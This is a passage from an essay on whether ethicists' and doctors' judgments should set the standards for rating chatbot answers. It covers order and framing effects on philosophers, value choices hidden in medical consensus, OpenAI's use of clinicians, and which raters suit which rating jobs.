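Critics often take such disagreement to show that ethics isn't a field of expertise. Cowley (2012), in *Expertise, Wisdom and Moral Philosophers*, contrasts it with science, where researchers usually agree on what kind of experiment would test a hypothesis, and argues that no experience could settle the dispute over abortion in that way. Ruth Shalit makes a similar comparison with surgery, where a surgeon can say that an operation is the right one because surgeons agree about the body and about what counts as success.

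McClimans and Slowther (2016), in *Moral expertise in the clinic*, reply that this idealizes medicine. Doctors have too little information about some aspects of a patient and too much about others, so they rely on experience and values to decide what matters. Some prescribe antibiotics more readily than others for the same symptoms, and patients seek second opinions because doctors can disagree.

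In the 1990s the movement for evidence-based medicine tried to reduce this variation. It ranked randomised trials and reviews of them near the top of a hierarchy of evidence, and expert opinion at the bottom. But a doctor still has to judge whether her patient is similar enough to the people in the trial.

Trials can also leave questions of value open. McClimans and Slowther discuss a 2003 study in which adults who had been deaf since before they learned to speak received cochlear implants and reported a better quality of life. Their lives may have improved because hearing is a direct benefit, or because society had given them too little support while they were deaf. If hearing is a direct benefit, a health service that pays for more implants might help patients, but if the problem was too little support, it might take money from services that would let deaf people live well without implants.

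The three psychiatrists who disagreed widely about chatbot answers were still experts in psychiatry, so disagreement among ethicists doesn't by itself show that they lack expertise. McClimans and Slowther conclude that ethicists, like doctors, can be experts as long as they make clear which values lie behind their advice.

Yet the comparison doesn't give ethicists much authority. It defends them by lowering the standard medicine sets, and McClimans and Slowther accept that neither doctors nor ethicists offer decisive opinions. They also note that doctors have to master an agreed body of knowledge and skills, while people still disagree about what a clinical ethicist needs to know. A developer can also check a doctor's predictions against what happened to her patients, but has no similar way to check an ethicist's verdicts.

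### Believing without understanding

The philosopher Alison Hills argues that even if reliable moral experts existed and we knew who they were, something would be wrong with simply taking their word. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot trained on an expert's verdicts whether to tell her dying father his diagnosis. The chatbot tells her to do it, and she does. Even if the advice was right, she may not be able to say why. If her father had asked never to hear bad news, she wouldn't know whether that mattered.

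Hills says the woman lacks "moral understanding", which includes being able to explain why an act is right and to apply the same reasons to similar cases. Hills also holds that a person who does the right thing only because someone told her to doesn't deserve full moral credit for it. Mintz-Woo notes that some philosophers go further and deny that a moral belief taken purely on trust can ever be knowledge.

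The best reply is that moral decisions affect other people, who may care more about what happens to them than about whether the person deciding understands why the decision is right. David Enoch has defended deference on these grounds. If the daughter is much more likely to wrong her father by relying on her own judgment than by taking advice, working it out alone puts her moral growth ahead of his interests. She can also act on the advice now and try to understand it later.

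Enoch's reply seems right for urgent choices with serious consequences for someone else. Hills's argument is stronger when there is time to think, or when a person is choosing how to live her own life. Hills's argument also favours a chatbot that gives reasons over one that only gives verdicts. A developer who rewards only the right conclusion may get a chatbot that only gives verdicts.

### Finding the experts

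The reply to Hills works only if the daughter can tell who is reliable. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, like Viehoff, raises the problem that we can check a supposed moral expert's verdicts only against our own or those of other people whose reliability is just as uncertain.

Even some defenders of moral expertise accept that identifying experts is a serious difficulty. Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* argues that clinical ethicists can be experts who offer substantive moral advice, but that a central obstacle is finding feedback to show how good they are. Archard is not persuaded by the problem of identification, and experts could indeed exist without our being able to recognise them, but a developer would still have to identify them in order to hire them.

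We can partly check an ethicist's judgment by seeing whether she has her facts right, whether her verdicts are consistent, and whether they change when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the questions. Passing these tests wouldn't prove that her verdicts are correct, but failing them would show that some aren't reliable.

#### The order of the questions

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected all groups by similar amounts. It even affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Depending on the order, 62% or 46% of them accepted the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them.

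*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), also by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, gave expertise a better chance to help. It tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path or drops him into it through a trapdoor.

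Participants who saw the diverting case first gave it an average of 3.2, on the good side of the scale. Those who had just read about the pushing or dropping gave it 4.2, slightly on the bad side. Being a philosopher didn't detectably reduce this order effect. Ethics professors seemed, if anything, more affected: 26% of them rated both cases the same when the diverting case came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among other philosophers, the share rose only from 42% to 52%, but with 99 ethicists in the sample, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

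The researchers also told half the participants to reflect, consider other ways of describing each case, and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers no less if they said they were experts on these problems or already had stable opinions about them.

#### The wording of the questions

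A second test used a choice between two programmes for a disease that will otherwise kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die. (A similar case about a nuclear accident gave similar results.) The table shows how many chose the gamble in the first such case they read:

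| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% | 40 points |

The difference between the two groups' shifts is small enough to be chance. The shifts might be reasonable if "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, because the two wordings would then describe different choices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because people who read a second case with the opposite wording shifted much less, although the words meant the same as before.

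Horvath and Wiegmann's results in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* were slightly more favourable to philosophers. They tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and lay people. The "saved" and "die" wording affected both groups. In another case, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the one affected lay people's answers but had no detectable effect on philosophers' answers. This advantage might not remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the groups didn't differ significantly over all five cases.

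These experiments are strong evidence that training in philosophy doesn't protect people from some well-known errors, whereas legal training seemed to protect the judges from political bias. But the experiments don't show that philosophers' moral judgments are no better than anyone else's, because two groups can be equally easy to sway and still differ in how often they are right. The cases are also artificial, and an ethicist who has months to write about assisted dying may do better than one who answers a questionnaire in a minute.

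*An empirical perspective on moral expertise* (Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. Respondents widely agreed that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems. They were more divided on whether philosophers are also better at judging them, though most thought so. Moral philosophers rated philosophers' judgment more highly than other respondents did. They may know their own abilities best, but they also have the most to gain from a high rating, and Leiter Reports' *An empirical study of philosophers' views about "moral expertise"* (2021) called their view rather self-serving.

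### Asking the public who sounds wise

Researchers can also ask people what they think of the moral advice they receive. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas and, on average, found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

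An earlier comparison found a smaller gap. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) asked online participants, MBA students and a panel of ethics experts to judge advice from GPT-4 and from Appiah's column. The usefulness ratings for the two sources did not differ significantly. When they had to choose, the online participants slightly preferred GPT-4's advice, but the students and experts had no clear preference.

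Both studies measured perceived expertise. If people can't check moral advice themselves, they may judge it by how clear, warm or balanced it sounds. In an earlier, similar study, people compared GPT-4's moral reasoning with undergraduates'. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the model's advantage to its style. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* also points to research showing that people don't always recognise good advice.

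A chatbot's high ratings also call for caution because developers train chatbots to produce answers that raters prefer. High ratings from people similar to those raters partly reflect the success of that training, whether it taught the model better moral judgment or only a more agreeable way of writing.

The comparison still weakens one reason a developer might want an ethicist's verdicts, which is that users will trust them. By that standard, GPT-4o already did slightly better than Appiah, a famous ethicist. Anyone who thinks Appiah's advice was wiser needs a reason other than the public's ratings.

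### What ethicists can contribute to ratings

Even if an ethicist's vote deserves no special weight, she can still help other raters vote better. Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers should show people what their own moral views imply, so that people can decide whether to keep those views. Doing this requires only weak moral expertise.

An ethicist can expose inconsistency in a rater's judgments. Suppose a rater prefers an answer that sends a feverish child to hospital when the chance of an emergency is 10%. In another conversation, she prefers an answer that keeps a child at home when the chance is 20%. By the threshold formula, the first choice makes sense only if a missed emergency is at least nine times as bad as a needless trip, and the second only if it is at most four times as bad. Perhaps the second family lives three hours from a hospital, which would make a needless trip worse. If there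 is no such difference, the rater should change one of her verdicts, and the ethicist can point this out without having a view about which one.

She can also test a rubric on cases its writers didn't think of. A criterion that awards eight points for accepting a competent adult's refusal of treatment may seem right for the man with heart failure, but it would also reward a chatbot for readily accepting Mr. Johnson's decision to risk death rather than lose a toe. The writers might be content with that, or they might realise that they want the chatbot to respect a refusal and also give the person reasons to reconsider, which requires two criteria.

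Knowledge of moral theories can help an ethicist find considerations that everyone else has missed. Doctors who compare a chatbot's answers about a feverish child will think about the child and the parent. A consequentialist would ask about the other patients, who wait longer in the emergency room each time a healthy child arrives. A deontologist might ask whether the chatbot has misled the parent to get the child to a clinic. An ethicist can raise both questions without knowing which theory is true.

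Many hospital ethicists already work this way. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* notes that several authors prefer consultants to mediate and help people deliberate, because telling them what to do seems to disregard their autonomy and the variety of reasonable moral views. A developer could similarly have an ethicist question the raters before they vote, without giving her a vote.

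People other than philosophers may also be able to find problems in raters' judgments. Mintz-Woo quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who denied that philosophers have any tools for moral problems that a novelist, lawyer or historian lacks. A nurse or a patient might notice things that an ethicist overlooks, and a language model could suggest considerations cheaply. A developer can test who is best at this by asking several kinds of people to comment on the same ratings, then counting how often the raters agree that a comment identified a real inconsistency or something relevant they had missed. The raters can recognise a good objection when they hear one, so they don't have to take the ethicist's expertise on trust.

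## When professional consensus hides a value choice

Suppose a developer shows ten doctors two answers about a feverish child, and all ten prefer the one that sends the child to hospital. Their agreement combines a factual estimate with a value judgment. The doctors may all put the chance of an emergency at 6%. They may also have learned to send any child whose chance is above 5%, a threshold that treats a missed emergency as 19 times as bad as a needless trip. A parent who thinks it is nine times as bad has a threshold of 10%, so the same estimate gives that parent a reason to stay at home.

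If all the doctors agree, a developer can't detect the 5% threshold from their ratings, and the chatbot learns it as if it were a medical fact. Disagreement would at least have shown the developer that there was something to explain.

### Where agreement comes from

Experts may agree because the evidence leaves little room for doubt. They may also agree because they had similar teachers, because the same verdict benefits them all, because someone chose people who already agreed, or because a committee turned a divided vote into a single statement. A developer can check for each of these:

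| Source of agreement | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Evidence | See whether experts with different training and interests reach the same conclusion, and whether their predictions come true |
| Shared training | Ask experts from another country, school of thought or profession |
| Shared interests | Ask equally knowledgeable people who gain nothing from the verdict |
| Selection | Choose a new panel by a different method, and check what kinds of cases the experts have seen |
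| Committee procedure | Compare members' private votes before the discussion with the published statement |

The bioethicists Pilkington, Caplan and Parsi (2025), in *In an Age of Anti-Intellectualism, What is the Value of Expertise?*, defend two checks of this kind. Other experts in the field should examine a claim, and it should hold up in practice, as when climate scientists correctly predict rising temperatures. The second check is harder to pass, because an expert's peers may share her blind spots. But no prediction could show that a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as a needless trip.

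Value choices therefore need a different test. A developer can explain the facts to the affected people and ask for their judgment, as with the chatbot replies that endorsed a user's view. If many of them still disagree with the experts, the evidence alone can't justify the consensus.

A consensus can fail one of these tests and still be correct. For example, most doctors learned from their teachers that antibiotics don't cure colds, and the claim is true.

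### Screening for breast cancer

Experts can agree within their own organisation and still disagree with other experts who have read much the same evidence. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. The American College of Radiology recommended one every year from 40. Britain's National Health Service invited women for one every three years, from 50 until they turned 71.

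None of these bodies needs to have misread the trials. Screening finds some cancers early enough to save a life, but it also causes false alarms, biopsies of healthy tissue and treatment for cancers that would never have done any harm. Suppose that screening 1,000 women throughout their forties prevents one death and causes 500 false alarms. If D is the value of preventing the death and f is the harm of one false alarm, then, leaving aside unnecessary treatment, screening is worthwhile when:

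D > 500f

Two committees can agree on every figure from the trials and still disagree about whether to recommend screening, because one would accept 1,000 false alarms to prevent a death and the other would accept only 300.

Factors other than values could also explain these differences. The British health service has to pay for screening from a limited budget, while the American task force doesn't consider cost. Radiologists earn part of their living from these scans, which is a reason to check whether shared interests influence their view. From 2009 until 2024 the task force recommended routine screening only from age 50. It then lowered the age, partly because new evidence showed that breast cancer had become more common among women in their forties.

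If a developer hired only American radiologists, nearly all of them might prefer an answer telling a 42-year-old to have a mammogram every year. A panel of British family doctors might agree just as closely on different advice.

Guidance differs between countries on many other subjects. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tests models on differences between 82 pairs of US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. Both editions come from one publisher and mainly reflect wealthy health systems, so guidance probably varies more across the world than between these editions. The researchers warn that grading against detailed guidelines may reward long checklists, which favors language models' tendency to recommend too many tests. A rubric that deducts points for every missing test but not for needless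 ones contains a value judgment about which mistake is worse.

### The 1973 decision on homosexuality

In 1952 the American Psychiatric Association's first *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, its official list of mental disorders, classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance". In December 1973 the association's board voted to remove it from the list.

The earlier consensus owed much to how psychiatrists were trained and which patients they saw. Drescher (2015) explains in *Out of DSM* that psychoanalysis strongly influenced American psychiatry in the mid-20th century, and that most psychoanalysts after Freud regarded homosexuality as an illness. Psychiatrists also based their views on patients who sought treatment, most of whom were in distress. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared psychological tests of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none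 of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance in the gay men. American psychiatrists largely ignored this and similar research.

Gay activists forced psychiatrists to pay attention by disrupting the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. They then spoke on panels about the stigma caused by diagnosing homosexuality as a mental disorder. In 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer appeared in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" and described the discrimination gay psychiatrists faced from colleagues.

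Hooker's study answered the factual question of whether gay men were more disturbed than other men. It couldn't settle whether a trait that causes neither distress nor impairment is a disorder just because it departs from a norm. Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who helped lead the association's review, proposed that a disorder must regularly cause distress or generally impair a person's social functioning. Some of his colleagues considered heterosexuality the best way to function. He replied that if falling short of the best were enough for a diagnosis, psychiatrists should also diagnose racism, religious fanaticism and male chauvinism (Zachar and Kendler, 2012, *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets*).

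Spitzer's definition was also a value choice, but psychiatrists could now see it and argue about it. The argument continued after 1973. The manual still had a diagnosis for people who were distressed by their attraction to the same sex, and critics asked whether people of colour who were unhappy about their race should also count as mentally ill. The association dropped the diagnosis in 1987.

Drescher reports that the committee responsible for the manual accepted Spitzer's reasoning. Zachar and Kendler instead report that Spitzer bypassed that committee because he expected to lose there, and won support from three others. Opponents then demanded a referendum, in which 58% of about 10,000 voters upheld the board's decision.

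A vote can't show that a condition is a disorder, though it can determine what goes in a manual. Zachar and Kendler think the decision was correct. They also argue that psychiatrists often can't leave such questions open, because patients need treatment and insurers need diagnoses. They want well-informed experts to settle these questions by consulting widely and using a process the wider profession considers fair. But the people with the diagnosis had at least as strong a claim to be heard as the profession did, and they had to disrupt two meetings before psychiatrists listened.

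If chatbots had existed in 1960, a developer could have hired a panel of American psychiatrists and found strong agreement that a good answer to a gay man would encourage him to seek a cure.

### What doctors think patients want

Doctors can also share a mistaken belief about what matters to patients. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012), a report for the British health charity the King's Fund, describes a 2010 study of breast cancer care. Doctors believed that 71% of patients would call keeping their breast a top priority, but only 7% did. Among patients considering chemotherapy, doctors expected 96% to call living as long as possible a top priority, and 59% did. The other 41% may still have cared about living longer, since patients can have several priorities.

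Mulley and colleagues call it a "preference misdiagnosis" when a doctor wrongly infers what a patient would choose if fully informed. Their example is Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure and breast cancer whose surgeon urges her to have a mastectomy. She later learns that a friend of the same age chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer did her any harm. Susan would have made the same choice if she had known about that option. Nobody investigates the mistake about her preference because the surgeon diagnosed the cancer correctly.

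A Canadian study came close to comparing doctors' judgments with those of informed patients. Expert physicians identified candidates for joint replacement from medical information alone. Researchers then explained the options and likely outcomes to each patient in a standard way, and only 8% to 15% wanted the operation. The physicians may have been right that surgery would relieve these patients' pain, but that doesn't settle whether the relief is worth a hard recovery and the risk of complications.

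Patients' first reactions aren't reliable either. In a study of back pain, learning about the evidence reduced the share of patients with a herniated disc who chose surgery from 47% to 32%. Among patients with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, the share rose from 29% to 39%. Herniated discs usually get better without surgery and stenosis usually doesn't, so the information helped both groups choose. Results for benign prostate disease are less clear. In one study, 40% fewer men wanted surgery once they understood the risk to their sex lives, but two later trials pointed in opposite directions, and both were too small to be conclusive.

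The test for shared interests applies to critics of doctors too. Mulley received royalties from decision aids, materials that help patients choose between treatments.

In *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), an article based on the report, the same three authors advise doctors not to rely on the question "What would I do in this situation?", because the patient may value the outcomes differently. A doctor who rates chatbot answers for strangers has little besides that question to guide the rating.

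### Doctors' views of life with a disability

Doctors can agree widely even when they weren't chosen for their views. *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of a random sample of US physicians in seven specialties, of whom 714 replied, a weighted response rate of 61%. When asked whether people with significant disability have a better, equal or worse overall quality of life than people without disability, 82.4% answered "a little worse" or "a lot worse".

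Many people with disabilities describe their lives more favourably than outside observers expect. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* cites interviews with 153 people with physical disabilities, in which 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities reported a good or excellent quality of life. Researchers call this the "disability paradox".

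The interviews don't prove the physicians wrong, because most people in a group can have good lives even if the group's average well-being is lower. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites research in which becoming disabled reduced people's well-being, in some cases for years. But healthy people tend to overestimate the emotional effect of a disability. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, they focus on what would change and underestimate how well people adapt. Most physicians could share this error, in which case asking more of them wouldn't correct it.

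Quality of life, like well-being, depends partly on value judgments, such as how much it matters that a paralysed man needs help getting dressed.

Shared interests may affect doctors' attitudes too. *‘I Am Not The Doctor For You’* (Lagu, Haywood and colleagues, 2022) describes three focus groups in which physicians complained that they were paid too little for accommodating patients with disabilities. Some had tried to remove such patients from their practices. Three focus groups can't show how common this is, and Iezzoni and colleagues didn't measure whether physicians' beliefs affected their treatment decisions.

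A rater with a gloomy view of disability could do harm without making an obvious medical mistake. If a newly paralysed person asks a chatbot what life will be like, the rater might prefer the bleaker of two accurate answers because it seems more honest.

### What OpenAI's clinicians decided and what they checked

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes changes to how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped. That number might suggest that clinicians set the standard for a good answer, but OpenAI's description of the work gives them a more limited role:

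| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Define the possible harms | OpenAI |
| Build "taxonomies", guides that describe ideal and undesired answers | OpenAI |
| Review the definitions and policies | Outside mental health and safety experts |
| Write ideal answers, analyse and rate the model's answers, and give general advice | Clinicians, each doing at least one of these |
| Grade answers in automated safety tests | Language models, applying OpenAI's policies |

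Besides checking, the clinicians made value choices. Anyone who writes an ideal answer to a suicidal user has to decide how warm to be and how firmly to urge the person to get help. The clinicians' advice may also have changed the taxonomies, but OpenAI doesn't say what changed or whether it rejected any of their objections.

OpenAI's main claim is that undesired answers became 65% to 80% less common, but "undesired" means not fully complying with the company's taxonomies. Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 answers found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first compares the new model with an earlier version of GPT-5 and the second compares it with the older GPT-4o.

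OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports automated tests in which language models checked answers for content that company policy disallowed. The pass rate on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. Like ProMedical's gains, this increase shows that the model learned the standard but doesn't establish whether the standard was right.

The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Without knowing how often they approved answers, we can't tell how far this exceeds chance. Some of the disagreement may have been about what a chatbot should do, as it was for the three psychiatrists who rated the same 360 answers. OpenAI still had to train the model to behave in a particular way, and it doesn't explain how it resolved the disputed cases.

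OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance may still involve a value choice. Its taxonomy treats exclusive attachment to the chatbot as a possible warning sign when it comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. In one model answer, a user says that they like talking to AI more than to real people, and ChatGPT replies that they deserve connection with others too. A psychologist knows more than most people about how isolation affects health, but she has no special knowledge of how hard a chatbot should push someone who is content alone to seek company. OpenAI could explain the risks of isolation to such users and ask which reply they would want.

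### Tests that physicians wrote

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to HealthBench, in which physicians' opinions determine what counts as a good answer. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, they argue that relying on expert opinion instead of stronger clinical evidence could turn regional biases and individual doctors' quirks into a general standard. They are especially concerned about poorer countries, where guidelines from elsewhere may not fit and benchmarks barely cover neglected tropical diseases. They propose rewarding models for following specified versions of clinical guidelines, with more weight given to recommendations backed by stronger evidence. Their proposal also allows exceptions for local circumstances and corrections once patients' outcomes are known.

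*GAPS* (2025) adds that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a clear rationale for ranking one above another. It addresses this by generating rubrics automatically from guidelines.

Guidelines would make it easier to trace where a criterion came from, but they wouldn't remove the value choices. A chatbot could cite an authoritative body whether it told a 42-year-old to have a mammogram this year or to wait until she is 50. Even strong evidence that screening saves lives doesn't determine how many false alarms are acceptable. Wieten (2018) argues in *What Counts as 'What Works'* that evidence-based medicine has values of its own that its literature seldom states. She wants people in each field to choose such values openly, based on their particular circumstances.

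Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, distrust both opinions and guidelines as sources of truth about treatments. They examined HealthBench Professional, a newer test with 525 conversations, and traced about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a guideline or similar document. Doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Physicians who write test criteria may therefore agree partly because they consult the same documents, even if they would treat their own patients differently.

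Kaul and Khurshid also show how little agreement reveals about accuracy. In 5,105 HealthBench cases, two clinicians and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. The model agreed with the clinicians about as often as they agreed with each other. Yet the same judgments are consistent with two very different possibilities:

| | GPT-4.1's accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy |
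|---|---|---|
| If GPT-4.1 is always right | 100% | 78.5% |
| If GPT-4.1 is right only when both clinicians agree with it | 66.2% | about 88% |

Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test models on data about what happened to real patients after treatment. Such data would help with factual questions, where doctors can agree and still be wrong. It could show that a drug adds two months of life and causes constant nausea, but not whether the two months are worth the nausea. Kaul and Khurshid accept that people are the final judges of qualities such as empathy and ethical alignment. Those people need not all be clinicians.

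### What professional norms contribute

A developer would be foolish to discard every professional norm that contains a value judgment. Doctors' duties to keep patients' information private, tell the truth and obtain consent are value commitments, and they reflect long experience of what goes wrong without them. Professions, courts and patients have argued about these duties in public. Pilkington and colleagues, who want people to defer more to experts, acknowledge that experts have grossly abused their authority. One of their examples is Tuskegee, where US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Modern rules on consent are partly a response to such abuses.

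Professional norms can also restrain a developer's commercial interests. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot more has a reason to reward answers that keep them talking, whereas a good therapist tries to help patients manage without her. OpenAI's rule against encouraging exclusive attachment fits the therapist's norm, and the company would find it harder to abandon the rule quietly if clinicians had publicly endorsed it.

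This restraint works only if clinicians can refuse and object in public. Otherwise, the company may just use their names to shift responsibility for its own choices. The case for deferring to a norm is also stronger if outsiders have had a real chance to challenge it. Patients and courts have tested the duty to obtain consent, but probably nobody outside medicine has examined the ten doctors' 5% threshold.

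### What developers could disclose

The number of experts and their rate of agreement don't show whether a consensus rests on evidence or on values. Developers could help readers tell the difference by publishing:

- the standard as it stood before and after the experts reviewed it, including the changes the company rejected
- how the company chose and paid the experts, where they trained, and whether they were free to criticise the result
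- agreement on factual questions separately from agreement on what the chatbot should do, along with how often the experts approved answers
- the reasons for each important weight or threshold, and the guideline and edition behind it
- the cases that divided the experts, and who made the final decision
- how informed patients or users judged the same answers

Suppose OpenAI published these details for emotional reliance, and 95% of clinicians agreed that an answer would make a user less likely to call a friend, but only 60% considered it undesirable. Readers would know that the clinicians largely agreed about the answer's effect but were divided about whether it was bad. If the company trained the chatbot to avoid such answers anyway, it should give users a reason that didn't depend on how many clinicians it had consulted.

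## Dividing a judgment between experts and others

Clinicians may agree about what effects an answer will have but disagree about whether those effects make it a bad answer. Asking more clinicians would only measure that disagreement more precisely. It wouldn't show whether clinicians are the right people to ask. Coyne argues that this depends on which of three jobs the developer wants its raters to do.

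### Three jobs for a rater

A developer may use raters to apply its own judgment to cases it has no time to consider. Those raters should answer as the developer would, and the developer has no reason to keep an answer that is wrong by its standards.

Raters may instead give the developer evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. A developer that ignores good evidence is being irrational, but it still makes the decision.

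Raters may exercise authority, meaning that their verdict gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks they are wrong. Coyne doubts that anyone gains such authority just by being hired to rate answers. A group might have it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to accept its decisions. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

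Each job calls for different raters and different methods:

| Job | Whom to recruit | Example question | Should raters agree? | How to combine ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgment | People who can predict its verdicts | Which answer fits company policy? | Yes, with the developer and each other | Usually by majority |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this dose correct? | Yes | Usually by majority |
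| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know its views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not necessarily | Keep the share on each side |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Should the chatbot be allowed to say this? | Not necessarily | By a fair procedure, often majority rule |

A medical degree qualifies a rater to give evidence only about facts. It doesn't help her predict what a company wants, and it makes her less typical of the public. She might know what patients think, but the degree isn't evidence that she does, since qualified doctors have misjudged what breast cancer patients cared about most.

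Even on factual questions, credentials are only a rough guide to how well someone judges. In a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues report that specialty, years of experience and peer recommendations typically don't predict how well experts judge uncertain matters. Experts do better when the task is fairly regular and they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. A developer should therefore test doctors on cases with known outcomes before relying on their estimates.

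Raters also need to know whose judgment to give. If the instructions ask only for the more "harmless" answer, one doctor may give her own opinion, another may guess what the company wants, and a third may imagine what patients would say. Coyne suspects that this confusion partly explains why raters often disagree.

### How InstructGPT chose its raters

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, is a clear example of the first job. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

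The researchers chose raters accordingly. Candidates ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own. The researchers also scored candidates' written answers to sensitive requests. They normally rejected anyone who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, though the cut-off wasn't strict.

A test like this can remove people for their values as well as for carelessness. Suppose it contains 100 comparisons. Any competent rater would judge 60 of them the same way, and the other 40 depend on how the rater weighs a person's freedom to decide against their safety. A careful candidate whose priorities are the opposite of the researchers' would match the researchers' answers on only 60 and fail. The raters who passed would agree closely with one another, partly because the developer had turned away those who didn't share its values.

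That would be a serious objection if the developer described these raters as representatives of the public, but not if it openly wants its own values in the model.

### Responsibility that developers keep

Coyne warns that a developer can say it trusted independent experts, or followed the public's decision, while choosing raters because they agree with it, writing their instructions and overruling them when it likes. If the chatbot then harms someone, the raters seem to share the blame, although the developer kept most of the control. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting a term from the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham.

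One way to check the raters' authority is to look at how their disagreements with the company were resolved. If the company always won, the raters were extending its judgment or, at most, advising it. We can't tell which role the clinicians had at OpenAI just from knowing that it consulted more than 170 of them.

A developer can legitimately keep the decision for itself. Coyne thinks companies have some right to choose how their products speak, so a developer needn't hold a vote on whether its chatbot should sound excited. He also sees an advantage in having one organisation clearly responsible for harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that sets a threshold for sending children to hospital should say that it set the threshold and that doctors supplied the probabilities.

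Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and giving each to people suited to answer it. Experts would check a drug dose, a representative sample would report what its community finds offensive, and a group with authority would decide how the chatbot handles political controversies. He admits that this leaves open how much each rating should count when they conflict, and suggests giving that question to one of the three kinds of rater. The two doctors who judged the answers for the man with heart failure disagreed only about this weighting.

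### Experts or the public

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare letting experts settle such questions with leaving them to the people affected. Their experts specialise in ethics, so they have a better claim to authority over values than a doctor or lawyer would.

The training method doesn't determine whether experts or others make the value judgments. A developer can train a reward model on the choices of philosophers or of a random sample of the public. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, and either group could write the list.

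The case for public decisions begins with uncertainty about which values are correct. A developer can't justify its rules by showing that they are right, because reasonable people disagree about values and may even disagree about whether there is a right answer. Giving everyone affected a say might justify the rules in a different way.

One argument is that the public would make better decisions, because people know what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum think this needs evidence, since people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. Another version relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right. But real voters influence one another, experts could hold a vote too, and the theorem applies only if there is a correct answer.

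A second argument concerns coercion. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to order meat because its developer objects to it. Steingrüber and Baum argue that this doesn't coerce a user who can easily shop elsewhere, any more than a vegan supermarket does. The refusal might be coercive if everyone had to shop through that assistant. Similarly, a parent can ignore a chatbot that recommends staying at home, but not if a health insurer pays for a hospital visit only when the chatbot approves it. The developer's threshold for recommending a visit then needs a much stronger justification.

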